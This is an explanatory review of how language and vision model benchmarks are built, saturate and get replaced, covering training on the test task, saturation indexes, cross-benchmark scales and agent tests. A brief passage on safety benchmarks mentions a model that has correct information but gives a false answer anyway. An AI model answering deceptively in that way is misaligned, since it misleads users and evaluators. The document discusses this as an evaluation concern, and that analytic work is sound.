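| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking barely changed. PNASNet dropped from first place to third, though its new score was almost the same as the leader's.

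If researchers had fitted their models to the old photographs, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most trial and error. In fact they lost slightly less. The new scores were close to

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

so a model that had scored 60% would get about 46%, and one that had scored 80% would get about 69%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were simply a little harder. They could recover almost exactly the original scores by using only the easiest photographs they had collected. A few details of how people select photographs can therefore shift every score by more than ten points, which is a good reason to distrust any claim that a model has passed "human-level" accuracy by a point or two.

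### A dataset unlike ImageNet

Recht and colleagues made the second ImageNet test set as similar to the first as they could. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) instead kept ImageNet's size, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 images in each, and changed almost everything else. ImageNot has unrelated categories such as "cleats" and "batter", whereas 147 of ImageNet's categories are dogs. Software used captions to pick ImageNot's images from a huge collection of web pages, and nobody checked the labels.

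Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on ImageNot. To avoid biasing the results toward the order they expected, they fixed the number of training attempts per design in advance. AlexNet scored about 40%, down from 57% on ImageNet, and the best design, EfficientNet V2, scored about 60%, down from 85%. All nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The relative gains also matched, with EfficientNet V2 about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

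Nine designs are a small sample, and Salaudeen and Hardt chose them because each marked a notable step forward. Large steps are easier to reproduce than small ones, although the nine included a few close pairs. Earlier researchers had also found that the ranking of models on ImageNet did not fully hold on some smaller, older datasets.

Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that a benchmark may not need clean labels to measure progress. This is plausible when the models are far apart in performance, as AlexNet and EfficientNet are. It is much less plausible when scores are near a test's ceiling, as on GSM8K, where correcting the answer key moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-to-last place to second.

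### Practice on the test task

Every design in the ImageNot experiment learned from the same images, whereas language models are trained before the test, each on a different and often secret collection of text. In his essay, Hardt compares the models to students and asks whether one would prefer a worse student who prepared well for the exam or a better student who prepared less. A model's score alone doesn't show which kind of student it resembles.

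*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025; first posted in July 2024) measured how much this preparation matters. "Training on the test task" is the paper's term for any use of knowledge about a test during training, short of training on leaked test questions. Qwen's developers, for example, mixed questions and instructions into their training text. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of data partly by checking benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider any of this cheating.

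They tested 56 base models, which had no assistant training. Reports of such practices became common in late 2023, so they compared models from before and after November 2023. Newer models have often had more computation, which raises scores too, so they estimated the difference at equal computation with this formula:

accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

C is the computation used in training, c is the amount below which models only guess, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. θ is the newer models' lead over older models trained with the same computation. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

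Next, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones much less. The researchers also switched some tests to cloze scoring, which doesn't show the model any answer options, so training on lettered options should help little.

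| Test | Gap between newer and older models, in points | Gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, lettered options | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, cloze | 0.1 | – |
| ARC, lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | – |
| HellaSwag, lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Neither the gaps after equal practice nor the two cloze gaps are statistically significant. Leaked answers don't easily explain the ARC and HellaSwag results, because a model that had memorized the answers should have done well in either format, but the newer models led only when the options had letters. MMLU's gap also nearly vanished under cloze scoring, so much of the newer models' advantage there came from being better at multiple choice rather than from knowing more.

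Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the gap themselves by giving practice only to the older models, which then scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without practice. Giving both groups more practice removed the difference again.

The GSM8K result may also reflect real learning, because working through 600,000 mathematics problems could teach a model mathematics, whereas learning to pick a letter adds nothing to its knowledge. In that case, models whose developers had included such problems from the start were better at mathematics on release, even though older models could catch up later. Comparing models at equal training computation also leaves out reductions in the computation needed to run them, which are an important kind of progress. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B and took a similar amount of computation to train, but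 it needs far less to run.

These experiments also bear on the dispute over emergent abilities. The older models' MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 10²² training operations, the amount used to train a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After practice on 64,000 examples, the rise began at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the amount used for a Pythia model with 410 million. Schaeffer and colleagues had attributed most sudden jumps to all-or-nothing metrics, but the jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the smoother Brier score. Lack of practice with the format seems to explain the MMLU jump better.

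### The same practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose making practice on the test task standard for all language models, since nobody can reliably detect or prevent it. Altitude training in athletics followed a similar course. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 meters above sea level, but the organizers did not ban altitude training, and it became normal for everyone.

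Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this on a larger scale in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They took 61 open-weight models from six families and 24 benchmarks that came with training data, including GSM8K, ARC and HellaSwag but not MMLU. They fine-tuned every model separately for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 models, and compared their rankings with those of the original models.

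They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0. The average τ over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after the models had equal practice. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked an average of 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before the practice and 12% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. GSM8K and MathQA both test mathematics, but their τ was only 0.55 before the practice, compared with 0.84 after it.

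Fine-tuning might have created this agreement by making all the models alike. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of them could have trained on. For base models, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterward, with an average τ of 0.78. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have revealed differences that already existed. For models already trained to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51, probably because that training raises test scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

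The method ranks models by potential, meaning how good they can become after some training. This is the right comparison for a company that plans to adapt a model to its own work. Someone who uses a chatbot gets the model as released, so the model that was better prepared at release may well be the better choice for them. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend reporting both results.

### Closed models and developers' incentives

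This evidence doesn't cover most of the models people use. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and companies with closed models often don't let outsiders fine-tune them easily. Zhang and colleagues reply that this is the companies' fault and that equal-practice tests would give the companies a reason to change. They may be right, but until the companies change, outsiders can't easily check whether the rankings of frontier models would agree as well.

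Many newer benchmarks also lack training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning to familiarize a model with a test without separate training examples. The method made the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA much more similar, as practice on training examples had done. Evaluators would presumably still need to be able to change the model, so the method would be of little use for closed models.

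Equal practice might also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives* models their competition as a game and looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer can gain by changing only its own strategy. The paper proves that current benchmarks lead to games with no such equilibrium, so some developer can always gain by preparing differently for the test. If evaluators tune every model before testing it, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality. The result assumes idealized developers, and real ones also care about things like cost and publicity. Still, it suggests that changing the rules would work better than appealing to honesty.

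### One general factor

If rankings on 24 tests mostly agree, the tests may largely measure the same thing. Zhang and colleagues examined this with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second combination that accounts for the most of the remaining variation.

| | First component | Second component |
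|---|---|---|
| All models, as released | 70% | 13% |
| All models, after equal practice | 86% | 7% |
| Qwen models, as released | 74% | 9% |
| Qwen models, after equal practice | 93% | 2% |

A single general factor therefore explains most of the differences between these models, and it rises with the computation used to train them. It probably explains more here than it would among close competitors, because the models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and the smallest are bad at nearly everything. Similarly, in a group of children aged four to 14, those who scored higher in reading would also tend to score higher in arithmetic and drawing, mostly because they were older.

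A strong general factor affects what an average can show. Suppose that 70% of the variation on every test comes from the general factor and 30% from something specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated, averaging n tests leaves the general part as it was and divides the specific part by n:

general share of the average = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30/n)

The general factor accounts for 70% of the variance in scores on one test, 93% for an average of six tests (the number on the Open LLM Leaderboard), and 98% for an average of 24. An average therefore measures the general factor well but is a poor guide to any particular skill. A few tests are enough to rank models on that factor, so a larger collection is useful mainly if someone reads the individual results.

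A strong general factor also makes combined rankings more stable. Hardt warns in his essay that the more varied the tests are, the more easily irrelevant changes can alter their combined ranking. In the example of HELM's mean win rate, weak models reversed the order of A and B in this way. When all the tests rank the models in the same order, any sensible way of combining the results gives that order too.

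Users' preferences are less uniform. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) ranks models with the same statistical method as Chatbot Arena, but separately for each combination of language and task, such as creative writing in Portuguese. Preferences between two models were considerably more lopsided in these groups than in groups formed at random or by the hour. A single ranking can hide such differences. If one group of users prefers model A 80% of the time and an equally large group prefers model B 80% of the time, the models tie overall even though each group has a strong preference.

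### Safety tests that follow capability

Some tests meant to measure safety also follow the general factor. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' results on safety benchmarks with a general capability score built from ordinary benchmarks. Many, but not all, of the safety results rose closely with capability, including those on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions and was part of the first Open LLM Leaderboard.

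The title refers to the risk that a developer presents an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. If TruthfulQA scores rise whenever models get larger, a higher score is not evidence that the developer did anything specific to make the model honest. The improvement can still be real, because a model that has learned more facts should repeat fewer misconceptions. But a test of honesty should be able to detect a model that has the correct information but gives a false answer anyway.

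### The case against general claims

The strongest objections to benchmarks concern what people infer from them. In 2021 Raji and colleagues criticized tests presented as measures of general ability. A benchmark can represent a task only if somebody has specified the task well enough to determine which questions belong to it. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who discuss this argument, use translation as an example. A set of English texts with German translations is one concrete version of the abstract task "language translation", and researchers can at least debate how well it represents that task. For "general language understanding", the stated aim of SuperGLUE, it is unclear what a representative set of questions would contain. MMLU has the same problem. Its 57 subjects are broad, but they reflect what students could find in free online sources, and there is no wider list of subjects of which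 they are a fair sample.

The general factor cannot fill this gap either. It shows that results rise and fall together, but not what ability they have in common. In the first version of their paper, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) left open whether the factor was model scale, general capability or something else.

Freiesleben and Zezulka reduce the matter to a simple formula:

measurement + assumptions → conclusion

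Researchers might find that Gemini Ultra answered 90% of MMLU's questions correctly and conclude that it matches human experts. That conclusion follows only with further assumptions, for instance that the questions represent what experts do and that the estimate of human performance is sound. Researchers should state the conclusion precisely, list its assumptions, look for evidence for and against each, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

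*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of several hundred language model benchmarks, found that many rely on vague or disputed definitions of the ability they test, and that few of the papers use statistical tests to compare models. Without a clear definition, readers cannot check whether the questions test the intended ability, and a one-point lead may be noise if nobody has tested it statistically. In the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* (2026), Truong and Koyejo likewise call for a move from ad hoc benchmarking to "principled measurement".

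### Choosing a model or describing what it can do

Hardt and these critics disagree less than they seem to. Salaudeen and Hardt explicitly warn against extending their findings about rankings to scores as measures of what a model can do. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that ImageNet can track progress in image classification, as long as it represents that task well and agrees with other reasonable tests of it. ImageNot provides evidence of that agreement.

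A stable ranking is enough for choosing the best of several models, but not for judging whether that model is good enough to use. Suppose three models score 30%, 20% and 10% on a test of reading medical scans, and their order is the same on every other set of scans. A company that wants a model to develop further can safely pick the first. A hospital that needs 95% should use none of them, but it would need the scores to know that. Claims that a model has reached human level or is safe enough to release also depend on the score itself, which a few harder photographs or a different prompt can shift by ten points.

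The two sides still disagree about how much a single ranking is worth. Hardt sees a stable ranking as a benchmark's main purpose. The critics want to know what the ranking measures, since hardly anyone cares which model is better at MMLU itself. For language models, the good evidence for Hardt's view is limited to fairly small open-weight models given equal practice, on mostly multiple-choice tests. Models that rank in the same order on 24 such tests can rank differently on tasks involving long novels, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below the older Claude 3 Opus.

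Both uses of a benchmark also require someone who can recognize a right answer, and Hardt's essay warns that evaluators are running out of ways to do this as models overtake them. Models can grade each other, but they tend to favor their own answers. Evaluators can correct for this bias with a small number of human judgments. But when the model under test is at least as good as the one grading it, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would.

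## 2025 to 2026: Saturation measured, and what replaced the old tests

A ranking is useful only if the gaps between models are larger than the errors in their scores. By 2024 the leading models were within a point of each other on MMLU, and people called the test saturated without agreeing on what that meant. Some meant that models had reached the human baseline, others that scores had hit a ceiling or that the best models could no longer be told apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation, turns the definition into an index and applies it to 60 benchmarks.

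### How large a gap has to be

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its makers could have asked, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. If a model gets a share s of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

and the 95% margin of error is about twice that. A model that gets 80% of 1,000 questions right has a standard error of 1.3 points and a margin of about 2.5 points either way. For the gap between two models, the errors combine:

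SE of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Both models answer the same questions, and a hard set lowers both scores, so the error of the gap is usually somewhat smaller than this formula gives. The formula assumes that the models answered different questions.

Running each question several times evens out a model's inconsistency but doesn't make up for a small number of questions. One current science test, the hard subset of CritPt, has 40 questions, and evaluators run each one five times. A score of 50% on it could still have a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points.

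### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that level, the benchmark is stagnant, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. The definition does not use a human baseline, because models that have passed the baseline can still differ from each other.

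The index compares the best model with the fifth best:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE of the gap

index = exp(−R²)

It is 1 when the top five are tied and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 "high", from 0.9 "very high" and below 0.01 "very low".

The standard error formula is unusual because it uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. The benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full number, the largest benchmarks would have such small standard errors that those benchmarks would hardly ever look saturated.

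Suppose that the best model scores 92% on MMLU and the fifth best 90%, and that the test has 14,000 questions:

| | Square root of n | Full n |
|---|---|---|
| Questions counted | 118 | 14,000 |
| Standard error of the gap | 3.7 points | 0.34 points |
| R | 0.54 | 5.9 |
| Index | 0.75 | about 0 |
| Label | High | Very low |

This two-point gap is almost six standard errors by ordinary statistics, far too large to come from the choice of questions. MMLU counts as highly saturated only because the index treats it as a test with 118 questions.

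This is partly defensible, because a two-point lead may mean little even when the sampling error is tiny. A different prompt or scoring method can move a score by several points however many questions there are, and so can errors in the answer key. But nobody derived the square root from measurements of these other errors, so the index is partly a judgment about how much a small lead should count.

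The effect is just as large on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test with 2,500 questions. The top five models were 11.4 points apart, and the index was 0.22, or "low". R was 1.23, but Akhtar and colleagues' 95% criterion for telling models apart requires an R of 1.96, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. By that criterion, the 11.4-point gap could be noise, although it is almost nine standard errors when calculated with the full number of questions.

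The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so the second condition is always met. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation but still count LiveBench among the highly saturated benchmarks.

Recalculating the index with the full number of questions instead of the square root left the benchmarks in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 11 of 60 (18.3%) kept the same label. The index is therefore better for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are than for counting how many are saturated.

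### What the 60 benchmarks had in common

Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high. They took most of the benchmarks from 61 reports that developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They included MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, but left out the full BIG-bench because it had no up-to-date leaderboard.

Older tests were somewhat more saturated, with 54.5% of those more than five years old having a high index, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. This trend was not statistically significant, so the claim in the paper's introduction that age strongly predicts saturation is too strong. When the researchers analyzed all the properties together, age and the number of questions were the two most consistent factors. A test's citation count made no clear difference once they accounted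 for its age.

Larger tests had lower indexes, partly because the formula depends on the number of questions. If the best and fifth-best models scored 92% and 90%, the index would be 0.75 on a test with 14,000 questions and 0.95 on one with 500. The advice to write more questions is still sound, because a larger test measures small gaps between models more precisely.

The most surprising finding was that private tests, whose makers keep the questions or answers secret, were no less saturated than public ones. Only four of the 60 tests were private, which is too few to rule out a substantial benefit from secrecy. Secrecy also mainly guards against contamination. A model can still saturate a private test by becoming good at the task, in which case the saturation reflects real progress.

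Free-form answers did not protect a test from saturation either. Multilingual tests looked less saturated than English ones, but they were also newer. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. The paper lists BIG-Bench Hard as unsaturated, although the best models already scored above 90% on it by early 2025. This is probably because its leaderboard is incomplete. A wide gap between the first and fifth models listed can produce a low saturation index even if the top model is near the maximum score. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that many leaderboards omit recent models.

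### Developers drop MMLU

Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, collected published scores in August 2026. Their four frontier models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. They found no MMLU score for any of them. The Indian company Sarvam AI did publish one for its largest model, which makes the following comparison possible:

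| Test | Sarvam-105B | Best of the four frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.6% | Not reported |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.7% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7% | 94.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 11.2% | 64.7% |

Sarvam's MMLU score is slightly higher than the 90.04% that Google announced for Gemini Ultra in 2023, but the model was 15 points behind the frontier on GPQA Diamond and 53 points behind on Humanity's Last Exam. MMLU still separates weak models from good ones, but it no longer distinguishes the best models from other good ones.

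Dropping MMLU makes models harder to compare. Smaller developers still publish MMLU scores and leading ones don't, so the two groups have fewer reported tests in common. A new model's results are also of little use for comparing it with one from 2023, when MMLU was often the main result a developer published.

MMLU's successors are also becoming outdated. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes a widely quoted average, the Intelligence Index. In October 2026, its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page listed MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam as "legacy evaluations". The company still included a small multilingual version of MMLU among its additional tests, which don't count toward the index.

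### GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

GPQA, released in November 2023, consists of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a web search. Most developers report results on its Diamond subset. Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had led the work on MMLU. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper on HLE, cites model scores above 90% on tests like MMLU as the reason for creating the exam.

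According to the research organization Epoch AI, HLE's 2,500 questions cover over 100 subjects and came from nearly 1,000 experts at more than 500 institutions. Contributors received $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

| Date | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam |
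|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 38.8% (GPT-4) | – |
| January 2025 | – | Under 10% |
| Late 2025 | 87.7% (Grok 4) | – |
| August 2026 | 94.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 64.7% with tools (Claude Opus 5) |
| Late 2026 | – | 80.2% on the Diamond version (Claude Fable 5.2) |

Scores on GPQA rose from not far above guessing to the mid-90s in less than three years. The figure of under 10% for HLE comes from Scale AI's account of the final round of testing. HLE included only questions that leading models had failed, so the models of the time were bound to do badly. As with MMLU-Pro, such a filter also tends to keep questions whose answer key is wrong. In 2025 the research group FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions might be wrong, and HLE's makers partly confirmed this.

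In September 2026 HLE's makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Its scores are not directly comparable with those on the original, because a cleaner test has a higher ceiling. Among models from five companies, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 80.2% by late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%, Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%, Qwen4-Max 44.9% and MiniMax M4 43.7%. Claude Fable 5.2's lead is about four standard errors, and the GPT and Gemini models are effectively tied.

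These five scores also show how much the saturation index depends on which models are included. The index is close to zero with all five, because the fifth model is 36 points behind, but it is 0.50 with only the top three.

Scale Labs, the company's research arm, now says high scores on MMLU and GPQA are no longer "strong signals of progress". HLE-Diamond could soon lose its value in the same way if scores keep rising, although they still had room to improve in late 2026.

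### Putting different tests on one scale

Replacing a test every year or two makes it hard to follow progress over time. Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, so readers can compare GPT-4 with models that were never run on the same tests.

The link between tests comes from item response theory, which Truong and colleagues also used to find faulty questions. The index applies the same S-shaped curve to whole benchmarks:

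expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A fitting procedure searches for the values that best match all the known scores at once.

Suppose that a is 0.1 for both an old test and a new one. Model X scored 73% on the old test, and model Z scored 73% on the new one. By the formula, each model's capability is ten points above the difficulty of its test, but this doesn't show which model is better. Model Y scored 95.3% on the old test and 50% on the new one, so its capability is 30 points above the old test's difficulty and equal to the new test's. The new test is therefore 30 points harder, and Z must be 30 points more capable than X, although they took no test in common.

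The method needs enough models like Y, and it works best when their scores are not close to 0% or 100%. For a given value of a, raising a score from 98% to 99% changes the estimate as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. A few errors in the answer key of an almost saturated test can therefore distort the link, unless other tests outweigh that test.

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
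| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 109.7 | 101.7 to 114.1 |
| Falcon-40B | May 2023 | 103.9 | 94.9 to 110.3 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | – |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

GPT-5 has no interval because the index fixes its value. The index also fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between the two models. The index ranks LLaMA-65B above Falcon-40B, though their intervals overlap. MMLU's original scoring also put LLaMA-65B ahead, but the faulty scoring on Hugging Face's leaderboard did not.

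Epoch AI found that the best score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since the first appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year among other models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. MMLU scores could not have shown this acceleration because they had already stalled. The index is much less useful for choosing among the top models, because the three best in the table are within a point of each other and their intervals are about six points wide.

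A single scale also assumes that the tests mostly measure one ability. This is a reasonable approximation, because Zhang and colleagues found a strong general factor among smaller models. But a model's position on the scale won't reveal a particular weakness, such as losing track of the plot of a novel.

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself and takes a weighted average. The October 2026 version of this average uses nine tests, none of them multiple choice. Tests in which the model can use tools make up 70% of the average, and those with private questions or answers make up 60%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on release, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55.

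The company also reported that the gap between the leader and open-weight models had widened from three points to 12. The new tests may be harder in ways that expose weaker models, or open-weight models may have been better prepared for the old public tests. Either way, the apparent size of the gap depended heavily on which tests were averaged. The company launched a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time.

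Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about language models, responded to the new version in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), arguing that "hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard". Developers know how to raise a given score if they can pay for it, but it is less clear how to write a test worth raising scores on.

### Testing agents

Most of the new tests evaluate agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix reported problems in real software projects. In Terminal-Bench it completes tasks on a command line, and in OSWorld it operates a computer.

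These tests are closer to the work people want done, but they are harder to run consistently. An agent consists of a model and a program that carries out the model's tool calls, and both affect the result. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, names its 12 agents after their models but measures each model and its program together. Two of its runs ended when the provider refused to continue, and they count as failures even though they may not reflect the model's ability.

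Grading is also more fragile in interactive tests than in MMLU, where it only requires comparing a letter with the answer key. In an interactive test, grading often starts when the agent takes a specific action to end the task. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) explains that if an agent's program ends a conversation in an unexpected way, grading may never start, and the software will usually record a failure. As with the full-stop error in DROP, the resulting score is wrong but looks plausible.

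Agent tests have also gone out of date quickly. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reviews 57 reports on leading models from seven laboratories. In a typical report, only a third of the agent results were comparable with those for the laboratory's previous flagship model. The last report to include SWE-bench Verified appeared in April 2026, when the ten best agents solved between 76% and 80% of the benchmark's tasks.

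This is closer to stagnation than saturation. Together, the ten agents solved 91% of the tasks, so each failed some that another could solve. In September 2024, the top ten scores spanned 19.2 points. Two years later, they were within 3.6 points of each other, and no two differed significantly.

The automatic tests that decide whether a fix works add further error. A stricter set of tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted fixes, while agents next to each other in the ranking were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. When Dong and colleagues corrected the results, eight of 18 neighboring pairs changed order, but deleting the same share of successes at random reversed about as many pairs. The order of close neighbors was therefore unreliable before the corrections, and the corrections didn't make it more accurate.

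### What pass/fail scoring throws away

Dong and colleagues argue that much of the problem comes from scoring each attempt as only a pass or a fail. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test measures how long the new query takes, checks whether the time is below a limit, and discards the measurement. An agent that barely meets the limit gets the same credit as one whose query is ten times faster.

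They reran 13 such tasks with four models, three times each, and kept the measurements. Pass/fail scoring could not separate Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a portfolio optimization task, all three passed every time, but Claude's median speedup was 10.9-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for the other two. On a task that involved recovering a damaged model, the median error varied more than 30-fold, from 0.016 to 0.60.

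The differences on individual tasks are large, but there is little evidence for an overall ranking. Across all 13 tasks, only one of the tied pairs, Claude and Gemini, differed significantly, and that difference was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at successful attempts.

ALE-Bench, a programming contest benchmark, gives stronger evidence because it has 40 problems and results for 145 models. Its official score divides the top ten models into three distinguishable groups. If models are instead scored only on whether they match the median human contestant, all ten fall into one group, although nearly half of all attempts beat that contestant.

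Raising the pass threshold shifts the range of ability that the test can measure without widening that range, because a single threshold can separate only models whose ability is near it. Requiring a model to match the contest winner splits the newer top ten into two groups, but it gives 89% of the older models a score of zero on every problem.

Dong and colleagues propose a graded score that compares each result with a baseline and a human or expert reference:

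score = log(result / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

Results worse than the baseline, or that fail a basic validity check, get 0, and the maximum is 3. Suppose a program originally takes 100 seconds and an expert's version takes 25:

| Running time | Pass/fail | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | Fail | 0 |
| 50 seconds | Fail | 0.5 |
| 25 seconds | Pass | 1 |
| 12.5 seconds | Pass | 1.5 |
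| 6.25 seconds | Pass | 2 |

Each halving of the running time adds half a point, so the score keeps rising after a model has beaten the expert. The limit of 3 prevents one extreme result from dominating the average.

Graded scoring works only where a task has a quantity to measure. Of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, 18 had one. None did in a sample of 30 from SWE-benchVerified, where tests only check whether the software behaves correctly. On MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, pass/fail scoring already separated the best models well, and graded scoring made them harder to tell apart because a few results were extreme.

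Another approach is to demand consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, which would normally make the test useless for comparing them. When they had to succeed consistently over repeated tries and closely related versions of a prompt, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, widening the spread from two points to about 12.

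Much of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that succeeds 97% of the time will succeed four times in a row only 88.5% of the time if its mistakes are independent. But the stricter score better measures the reliability someone needs from a model that does the same job every day. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results reflect how reliably models read images more than how well they reason with text.

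### Who relies on the scores

Since Hugging Face archived its leaderboard and HELM went into maintenance mode, people who want independent results have depended more on organizations such as Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI. Akhtar and colleagues say that scores influence investment, marketing, public policy and decisions about which model to deploy. They don't measure how much weight buyers give to scores, and there is little direct evidence on this.

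Terminal-Bench 2.0 could not separate its top ten agents. Dong and colleagues could compare the costs of four of them at list prices. The median cost of an attempt ranged from $0.44 to $2.47, and the cheapest agent used the model with the highest price per token. For a company choosing among tied agents, a fivefold difference in cost is likely to matter more than a half-point lead.

Governments use benchmark scores to track programs they fund. India supports 12 organizations that are developing their own models. Agarwal and Jain, who work for an Indian government agency, tried to assess these organizations from public results, but only Sarvam AI had published scores in several areas. They found none for most of the others, which could mean that a model was weak, unfinished or untested. They recommend that evaluators of publicly funded programs consider whether benchmark results have been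 published.

Regulators rely on benchmarks too. In slides on their study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) point to Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which includes benchmarks among the possible evidence for classifying a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. They also mention Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software.

Saturation affects regulators differently from buyers. A buyer comparing the best models needs a test that separates them, but a regulator may only need to know whether a model can do something dangerous. A valid test can still show this even if every leading model passes it. Akhtar and Reuel consider a saturated test with known validity problems the worst case, because it creates false confidence that the question is settled. They also warn that a fixed list of benchmarks in a regulation may become outdated faster than officials can revise it.
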